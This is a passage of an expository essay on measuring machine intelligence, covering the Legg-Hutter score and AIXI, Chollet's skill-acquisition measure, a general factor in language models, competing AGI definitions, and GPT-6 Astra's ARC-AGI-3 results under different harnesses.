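Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding K would require knowing which short programs eventually print the right output and which run forever, and no general method can determine this. A practical test would have to use a sample of environments and a substitute for K, such as a measure that also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building such a test was "not straightforward".

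### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives simpler ones a higher probability, using the same 2^(−K) weights. After each observation it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted badly become less probable. Before each action it considers every possible future under every remaining hypothesis and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It experiments when it expects the knowledge to increase its later reward.

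AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher average reward across all computable environments, given those weights, but other agents can still do better in particular environments. Legg and Hutter give the example of a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and, for each one, asks "Yes or No?" He gives the note to anyone who says yes, but on the thirteenth round he shoots anyone who does. A clever player, and presumably AIXI, would soon learn to say yes every time and would be shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

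AIXI shows that the scale has a maximum, and nothing in the mathematics puts humans near it. But AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it, and its mathematical definition is no evidence that engineers can get much closer to it than humans are. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more compute, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for each equal gain in intelligence. Physical limits also apply.

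AIXI also differs from any real machine in that it is not part of its environment. It considers only computable environments, and because AIXI itself is not computable, none of them can contain it. A real machine runs on hardware that someone can unplug, and it shares the world with other machines like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is a recent attempt to extend the theory to agents that are part of their environments.

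Prediction is the closest link with current systems. A language model that learns to reduce its error, −log p, is also learning to compress text, because the better you can predict a text, the fewer bits you need to store it. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a huge model this way roughly approximates the predicting half of AIXI, and that adding planning would follow AIXI's design. This is some reason to think that present methods are not inherently limited to the human level. Genewein and colleagues call such arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", which seems right, because we can infer little from a theory of unlimited compute about what will happen with a few more years' worth.

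### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists call this language, or the idealised computer that runs it, the reference machine. The definition of the Legg-Hutter score does not specify which reference machine to use.

Suppose there are only two tasks, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits. Their weights are then 2⁻² = 0.25 and 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125. Agent A gets 0.9 on the first task and 0.2 on the second, so its score is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.03125, or about 0.231. Agent B gets 0.5 and 1.0, for a score of about 0.156. Now choose a different reference machine, on which the first task takes 5 bits to describe and the second takes 2:

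| | First task | Second task | Score with complexities 2 and 5 | Score with complexities 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.266 |

A was well ahead and now B is, although neither agent has changed.

The choice of machine can greatly change the weights, because the score uses K as an exponent. Any general-purpose machine can run another's programs once it has an interpreter for them, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of the interpreter. This is the usual argument that the choice hardly matters, but adding a constant to K multiplies the weight. In the example, a difference of 3 bits changes each weight by a factor of 8. A difference of 100 bits could change one by a factor of about 10³⁰.

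In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed how badly AIXI, the agent from Hutter's own theory, can perform with a poorly chosen reference machine. They constructed a machine on which one particular world is very simple to describe. In that world, an agent that departs from a fixed rule never gets any reward again. An AIXI built on this machine obeys the rule as long as it expects reasonably good rewards from doing so, and therefore never discovers that the punishment is imaginary. If the rule predicts only one bit in three correctly, AIXI keeps following it and does worse than it would by tossing a coin.

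So an AIXI built on one machine can get nearly the lowest possible score when measured by another. There is also a machine on which doing nothing is very nearly the most intelligent policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes a case where a version of AIXI with limited computing time takes no actions at all. Leike and Hutter concluded that the Legg-Hutter score is "entirely subjective".

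These machines are contrived, and one reply is that any natural machine would give reasonable weights, but nobody has managed to say what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to find a stable ranking of machines by how easily they simulate one another, which showed that none exists. You could instead require short interpreters between your machine and some ordinary one, but a bad machine can still meet that requirement. If the rule only has to yield more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the bad machine needs an interpreter of only about 10 bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Somebody also still has to choose the ordinary machine.

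Another reply is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent can escape the imaginary punishment by testing it. But some punishments are real, and Leike and Hutter point out that one such agent has to try actions that it knows will probably turn out very badly. More exploration also fixes only the agent's behavior, since the score would still depend on the machine.

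Genewein and colleagues avoid most of the problem by not using the score literally. They need only the idea of a continuum, with superintelligence far above human-level systems. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of present and future human interest. That restriction is sensible, but it gives up the absolute scale that Legg and Hutter wanted, because people would then choose the tasks.

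For superintelligence, a better reply is that some comparisons do not need weights. An agent that got 1.0 on both tasks in the example would beat A and B on any reference machine. Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses people in every intellectual activity, so nobody has to decide how much chemistry counts compared with chess. This kind of comparison works for a list of things that people do, but not across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that for every agent you can invent an environment that rewards its behaviour and punishes a rival's. The weights matter when a machine is far above people at some tasks and below them at others. The question of whether such a machine is more intelligent than a person may then have no answer until someone says which tasks matter.

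Simplicity seems a poor basis for deciding how much each task should count. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is advice about what to believe, and in the Legg-Hutter score it also determines how much each task counts. Noughts and crosses shouldn't get more weight than medicine just because it is much simpler.

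### Skill and the ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by performance at all. He argued that developers can reach any level of skill at a known task by building in the answers or supplying unlimited training data. A program that stored enough game positions and copied the best move from the most similar one could master almost any video game, but it would be hopeless at anything else. Chollet thought intelligence lies in the process that produces a skill, so he defined it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

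His formula, slightly simplified, is

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as success and ω is the value we put on reaching it. C is a possible course of training that leads the system to success, p(C) is its probability, and Σ sums the results over all such courses. P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contained before training. E stands for experience, the relevant new information it received during training. GD is the generalisation difficulty, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of a good solution the training and the system's starting state do not supply.

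Chollet gives a small example of generalisation difficulty. A system learns that the point −0.75 is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true", and then has to label −0.1, which is also "true". The shortest rule that fits the training data, "true if above zero", gets this wrong because it discards the positions of the training points. A longer program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

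Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs 0.4 units of experience and the other needs 0.9. The formula gives the first a score of 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and the second a score of 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5, so the first is twice as intelligent on that task. The giant table of answers, which does so well on the Legg-Hutter score, gets almost nothing here because it contained the solutions from the start and had nothing to generalise.

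Chollet's definition takes into account how efficiently a system learns, which the Legg-Hutter score can miss. If two students get the same mark and one of them studied for a tenth of the time, most people would call that one cleverer. But his definition does not provide an absolute scale either. Its quantities rely on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute them exactly, and he acknowledges that the values ω are subjective. Chollet thinks this is unavoidable, because a measure of intelligence only makes sense for a chosen range of tasks, and human tasks are the only range we can assess now. He turned the idea into a set of visual puzzles, which grew into the ARC-AGI benchmarks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that such a benchmark may only measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

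The main difficulty for superintelligence is that a machine can be highly capable without learning efficiently. A machine might need a thousand times as much data as a person to learn chemistry, and then do chemistry far better than any chemist. Chollet would not call it very intelligent, but if it did the same in every other field, it would satisfy Good's definition. Efficiency matters most where data are scarce, as in a new science or a sudden crisis, and a machine that learned slowly might fall behind people there. Chollet saw no reason to think that human efficiency is an upper limit.

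### The general factor in people and machines

Psychologists have evidence that one number can describe a good deal of human intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Statisticians can find the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that this general factor, called g, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. Different sets of tests give almost the same factor, and it predicts performance at work and in education.

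Researchers disagree about what g is. It may be a property of the brain, such as processing speed. Or it may arise because each test draws on many small mental processes and any two tests share some of them, or because abilities help one another as a child grows up. Reading well, for instance, makes it easier to learn other things. If either of the last two explanations is right, g summarises a person's abilities without causing them.

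Whatever its cause, g describes differences between people. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no general factor, but we could all still think. Chollet compares g to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and do sit-ups well, so a statistician would find a general factor of fitness. That wouldn't mean a very fit person could cope with every physical environment, including the surface of Venus.

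A general factor of intelligence need not exist in machines, because they can have very different designs. People have similar brains, and nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that are useful elsewhere. We can reasonably infer that a grandmaster could learn other difficult things. We can't infer this about Deep Blue, because its engineers built it only to play chess. A machine's high IQ score could be just as misleading if its makers had written a separate program for each type of question.

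Language models, however, do seem to have a general factor, and it explains more of the variation in their scores than the general factor does in people. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac put the share at about 66%, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that their factor affected every benchmark in the set. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

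This factor is not necessarily the same as human g. Newer models are usually better than older ones at everything, which by itself makes all the scores rise together. Similarly, vocabulary would correlate strongly with shoe size among children aged four to sixteen, because both increase with age. The models also learn from much the same text, and companies improve them with the well-known benchmarks in mind. Ilić and Gignac thought the scores reflected achievement more than intelligence. All these studies covered only language models, so adding chess engines and other narrow systems would probably weaken the factor.

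The general factor may also be weakening among language models. Krakauer found that on four benchmarks it explained 92% of the variation between models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% for those released from September 2024 onward, when developers began training models specifically for long reasoning. The second figure comes from four models, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a general factor in machines depends on how people build them and that a new training method could change it.

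### Whether any intelligence is general

Some critics reject the idea of general intelligence altogether, often appealing to the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s. According to one of these theorems, every program that learns to sort things into two classes is right exactly half the time on examples it has not seen, if you average over every possible way of labelling the things.

The proof is easy to see in a small case. Suppose there are four objects and each is either red or blue, which allows sixteen possible labellings. A learner sees the colours of three objects and has to guess the fourth. Whatever the first three colours were, two of the sixteen labellings are still possible, one with a red fourth object and one with a blue one. If all sixteen are equally likely, no method of guessing can beat a coin toss, so even the most intelligent learner does no better than one that always guesses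 red.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes that every labelling is equally likely, which isn't true of the actual world. Legg and Hutter give this reply in defence of their own score, which gives simple environments more weight. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues make the same point about real data in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). Nearly all the strings in a uniform sample are patternless, and fewer than one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Real data sets compress very well, though, and a learner that prefers simple patterns can exploit this.

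Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether the same preference helps in unrelated fields. They gave neural networks designed to recognise images tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged to look like pictures. The networks still learned to make useful predictions, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. Language models favoured simple number sequences, even before training. So one learner can do well on many kinds of real problem, and superintelligence needs no more generality than that. A scale of intelligence still needs some assumption about which tasks are likely or important, because the theorem shows that without one, no learner is better than any other. Leike and Hutter's results show how much can depend on that assumption.

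Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has a different argument. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that human intelligence is not general "in any meaningful way". Evolution made us good at what we needed for survival, and we do not notice our blind spots. The paper uses the example of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever. He is obviously good at chess compared with other people, but an ordinary computer can beat him easily. Chollet lists similar gaps. For example, people find short routes through a set of points quite well but are bad at finding the longest one, and they can hardly handle puzzles in four dimensions.

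Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that human brains can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The dispute is largely about what "general" means. Goldfeder and colleagues are right about the brain's limits, but most of the problems beyond them are patternless ones that nobody wants to solve. Hassabis and Musk are right that people can learn an impressive range of things that evolution never prepared them for, including algebra and the piano.

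Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will beat generalists, because a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. But the number of human activities is finite, and learning one task often helps with another. A general system could also use specialised tools, as a person can use a chess engine. Even if it lost to the best specialist system in every field, it might still outperform every human.

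So LeCun's argument is not much of an objection to superintelligence. If people are specialised animals who are bad at chess, a machine has more room to surpass them than if they were close to some universal maximum. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal for the field, an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do and can also do useful things we cannot. They decline to call it general, but once it had learned all of that, it would be very hard to distinguish from a superintelligence.

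## Human-level general intelligence and whether it has been reached

Most researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for an AI system that performs about as well as a human across most cognitive tasks. They disagree about which human and which tasks, and in September 2026 this became a public argument. On 3 September, OpenAI released the language model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed his audience to "the AGI era". Days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

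### Three working definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Wu Jiangfeng (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "What would count as AGI really arriving?"), splits this into three conditions. The system must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and do it largely by itself. It does not need consciousness, emotions or a human way of thinking.

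No individual human would meet the charter's definition, which describes something well above any one person's abilities. A good accountant does not outperform other people at most kinds of work, and could not do many of them at all. The definition also leaves out abilities that nobody pays for, and it is vague about physical work. Nurses and plumbers do economically valuable work, so a system without a body might not meet the definition, however clever it was.

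*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. A narrow system handles one kind of task, while a general one handles a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. The lowest level of performance is Emerging, which means about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A Competent system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an Expert system matches the top 10% of skilled adults, and a Virtuoso system matches the top 1%. A further level, for systems that outperform all humans, corresponds to superintelligence. A general system only has to reach a level on most tasks, so a Competent AGI could still be bad at a few things.

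Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the grid put the leading language models at Emerging AGI. On evidence through 2025, no public system had reached Competent, the level that matches most earlier ideas of AGI. Unlike a yes-or-no definition, the grid lets people describe a system as general but not very good. But Morris and colleagues did not supply a list of tasks, so two people could put the same model at different levels. Wu reports that Google DeepMind has since divided general intelligence into ten cognitive abilities for evaluation. This should make such disputes easier to settle.

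*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) did supply the tasks. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, so people who disagree about a lot else can apparently accept the definition. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistics on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

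This test covers mental abilities but not physical ones. It includes what educated people commonly know and can do, but not the specialised know-how that employers pay for. A system could therefore score 100% and be unable to do most skilled jobs, like an educated adult with no training. A system that does most office work very well could also score below 100% because it couldn't keep a musical beat, which is one of the skills tested.

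### Whether strengths can make up for gaps

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. The table shows each model's score as a percentage of the maximum for each ability.

| Ability | Example of what the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and composing text | 60 | 100 |
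| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Holding a list in mind and updating it | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a new story later on | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is odd in a picture | 0 | 40 |
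| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Reading and reacting quickly | 30 | 30 |
| Average | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Developers normally do not change a language model's weights after training, so what the model works out in one conversation is not available in the next unless other software saves it and supplies it as text.

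An average of 57% suggests that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that averaging lets brilliant mathematics cancel out a missing memory, and proposed a family of averages that differ in how far they allow this. For n scores s₁ to sₙ,

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and for very negative p only the lowest score matters. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. A single zero makes the product zero, so GPT-5's score of 0% on memory storage gives it a geometric mean of 0%. If that score rose to 30%, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise to about 54%.

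Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for every p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. These figures depend on how zero scores are handled. To keep zeros from reducing the geometric mean to zero, Fourati replaced them with one part in a million, which gave GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would have given about 39%. A zero means only that the model passed none of the test's items, and nobody measured whether its real ability was closer to a millionth or a hundredth.

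Fourati also pointed out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles descended from Chollet's, were closer to 24% than to 57%. Versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%. This is weak support because the puzzles do not test long-term memory, so a model could master them and still have the weakness that lowered GPT-5's score. By November 2026, a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2, had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

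Equal weights are also questionable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argued that speed and memory should not count the same, because a slow system can still learn and reason, whereas a system that retains nothing cannot build on experience. Yet Reynolds's illustrative weights give memory storage 7% and speed 6%. Memory therefore counts for less than it does under equal weights, and GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to about 64%. Memory gets a low weight because Reynolds relied heavily on how closely each ability correlates with the general factor in human test scores. Nearly everyone can form new memories, so this ability can explain little of the difference between people's scores, even though it is essential.

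Reynolds also complained that Hendrycks and colleagues test a system only once. If a model scored 70% on some reasoning problems and 30% on similar ones in a new session the next day, its official score would be 70%. This is a strange example for a language model, whose weights are the same the next day, but the worry does apply to anything the model learned during the session. Reynolds suggested teaching the model something and testing it after a delay, without access to the earlier conversation.

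Averaging makes sense if each task draws on a single ability, because a system that lacks one ability then fails only the tasks that need it. If most tasks draw on several abilities at once, lacking one impairs performance on nearly all of them. The American patient Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. He continued to do well on intelligence tests but needed others to look after him for the rest of his life. An average describes his test results fairly well, but something like a geometric mean better describes how he could live.

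But a notebook would have helped Molaison more if he could have read it in a second, as a language model can. If software can store what a model learns and return it at the right moment, the gap may matter much less than one would expect from a score of zero. Reynolds thinks some aids of this kind only disguise a missing ability. The tests of Astra provide some evidence of how much such aids help.

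### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's most striking result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. Each game has a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and some permitted actions. Nobody tells the player what the squares represent, what the actions do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experiment.

A system's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions it needs on each level. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as a human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. This excludes people who failed the level, so a score of 100% is better than typical human play. OpenAI's *How enabling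 two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. The best verified result was 0.51% in March, and in May ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put two leading models below 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a test.

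Under the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With an adapter that used OpenAI's own features, it also kept its private reasoning from one move to the next, and software condensed the record when it grew too long. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July because it discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The model also eventually lost access to older moves. When OpenAI fixed both problems for GPT-5.6 Sol, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text.

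With the adapter, Astra scored above 96% even when ARC Prize set reasoning effort to zero. Without the adapter, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the effort setting. This suggests that a lack of memory limited Astra in the standard tests more than a lack of reasoning ability did.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness, because it puts every company's model under the same conditions. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with only its own notes. But the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember their thoughts from earlier moves. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

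The higher score is still not due to the model alone. In July, Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games with two models that were already available, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. They changed no weights, but their harness made the models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. Anyone can study the public games in advance, so this is weaker evidence than a score on the games that ARC Prize withholds. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the public leaderboard, using a compressed version of a freely downloadable model on a single graphics card. Frieder attributes this score to a combination of many design and training choices, and it does not measure how close the system is to AGI.

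The gap between the harnesses also persisted after Astra. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score, 81.2%.

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra learned unfamiliar games with less trial and error than people needed, which is good evidence that it meets part of this definition. But ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop added that the evidence was lacking, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike starting a business. ARC Prize plans to launch its next benchmark,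 with tasks that need new ideas, in early 2027.

### How Astra compares with the definitions

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Turing's imitation game; the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must produce something its designers cannot explain; and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which it must do people's jobs. Another is the coffee test, attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could offer evidence only from earlier GPT models. It concluded that researchers have "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed components of general intelligence.

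Astra's scores on other benchmarks vary widely:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Office processes | 41.4% |

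Wu infers that Astra nearly matches or beats people on tasks with clear rules and checkable answers, but often fails at long, vaguely specified office work. The pattern is real, but the scores alone do not show that Astra is below human level at anything. Without an average office worker's score for comparison, 41.4% on office processes could be better or worse than that worker would do. Humanity's Last Exam is so hard that no individual could come close to 57%.

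OpenAI's definition requires a comparison with human workers, and OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) therefore left open whether Astra met the company's standard. Reliability gives some reason to doubt it. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?"), Astra can work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept, but for only 70 minutes at an 80% success rate.

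On the grid of Morris and colleagues, Astra is surely past Emerging in mathematics and in learning new games. It is a Competent AGI if it matches the median skilled adult at most mental tasks, which is plausible but hard to establish without an agreed list of tasks. On the ten-ability test, the result depends largely on whether Astra can store new memories permanently. The ARC-AGI-3 adapter preserved its reasoning within a game, but Huxiu notes that Astra discarded the notation it had invented once it was finished, so it did not build up knowledge from one task to the next. If Astra cannot store new memories permanently, it has at least one serious gap and would not count as an AGI under a strict reading of the definition.

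Some people have also credited Astra with other systems' achievements. At about the same time, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof and Astra helped check it. The result is strong evidence of how far AI has advanced, but several systems that each excel at something are not one general system unless someone can combine them.

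### Whether AGI arrived years ago

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that AGI already existed, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas says in Musser's article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He accepts that a language model, like a chess engine, trains on a single task, but thinks predicting text is special. Knowing some physics helps a model predict the next line of a physics textbook, for example, and people can then ask such a model to do an open-ended range of things.

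One objection is that language is a separate faculty in people. Someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. This seems reasonable, since a machine does not need the same internal divisions as a brain.

He also separates generality from the level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good at anything. Morris and colleagues' classification of such models as Emerging AGI is consistent with this distinction. People who deny that the models of 2023 were AGI mostly have a higher level in mind. A 2026 comment in *Nature* went further than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's point about generality and argued that human-level AI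 already exists. One argument for that position is that a person can have general intelligence without being good at everything, as with a professor who cannot drive, draw or remember faces.

The critics have different complaints. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher who was an early supporter of work on AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet, or use a huge amount of computing power for the simplest query. He said it would have read much less than we have and would learn and reason better. Language models do train on far more text than a person could read. Bach's standard is close to Chollet's, in which efficient learning is part of intelligence. Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 only partly answers his complaint, because ARC Prize counted the actions Astra took inside the games and not the data it had trained on beforehand.

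Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has been using Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. This is a good reason to deny that Astra is a superintelligence, but a machine that could do whatever an experienced AI researcher does would be at least human-level. Goertzel's other complaint, that Astra lacks a creative spark, is more relevant to whether it has reached human level, but it is difficult to test because people disagree about which results are creative until long after they appear.

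In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus called the system impressive and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had recommended for years. But he said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Huxiu describes an AI system that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave uncritically, and lost $62,000 in four months. Many human shopkeepers lose money too, so one shop proves little, but a few hundred AI-run shops would make a good test of Marcus's prediction.

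Marcus and Miles Brundage had earlier agreed on a list of ten very different tasks and said that a system able to do at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. This test is more useful than most definitions because two people who disagree about AI wrote down in advance what would change their minds.

Some of these disagreements are about words, and others are about facts. Even with a complete record of what Astra can and cannot do, Agüera y Arcas and Bach would probably still disagree, because they already accept most of the same facts and apply the word differently. Brockman and Marcus would have much less to argue about, because they differ over how often Astra fails outside tidy problems, which the record would show. It is also a question of fact whether Astra could learn a job over several months and whether saved notes can replace memory.

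Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on performance but failed under the ten-ability test, the Levels of AGI grid, and definitions based on efficient learning. It could not be judged under the economic definition because nobody had shown that the systems could replace workers. The evidence was the same throughout, so changing the definition was enough to change the verdict. However, Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and another person might have reached somewhat different verdicts.

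The AGI label once had legal consequences as well. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to contain a clause that would take effect when AGI arrived, and that the companies replaced it with fixed terms. When a journalist asked Brockman whether he was officially declaring AGI, he replied that the word no longer had anything to do with that agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently come close to dismissing the term as irrelevant marketing. The company's announcement therefore adds little to what the test results show about Astra.

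### Jagged profiles and the human level

Researchers call a capability profile jagged when a system is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. GPT-5, for example, scored 100 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage. People have uneven abilities too, but someone who is excellent at mathematics can nearly always remember what happened yesterday. A language model that is excellent at mathematics may lack such a basic ability, because its abilities depend on what its developers could train. Developers can easily score a proof or a piece of code automatically, but a year of management is much harder to score.

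A jagged system has no single date on which it reaches human level. Suppose a system has ten abilities and one of them catches up with people each year. It would meet a definition of AGI that requires most of these abilities in the sixth year, and one that requires all of them in the tenth. By then the first ability would have had nine more years to improve. The first system to meet the strictest definition would probably be far beyond people in most respects, so it might be close to a superintelligence. Goertzel called the human level "an arbitrary point" and expected machines to pass it anyway.

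The date also depends on the standard of reliability, which accounts for the difference between Astra's 12 hours and 70 minutes, and on whether the human in the comparison is an average adult or an expert. Price matters too, because a machine that matches people at a much higher cost has reached human level in a scientific sense, but few businesses would have a reason to use it. ARC Prize spent about $19,000 on the run in which Astra scored 99.9%, and paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed.

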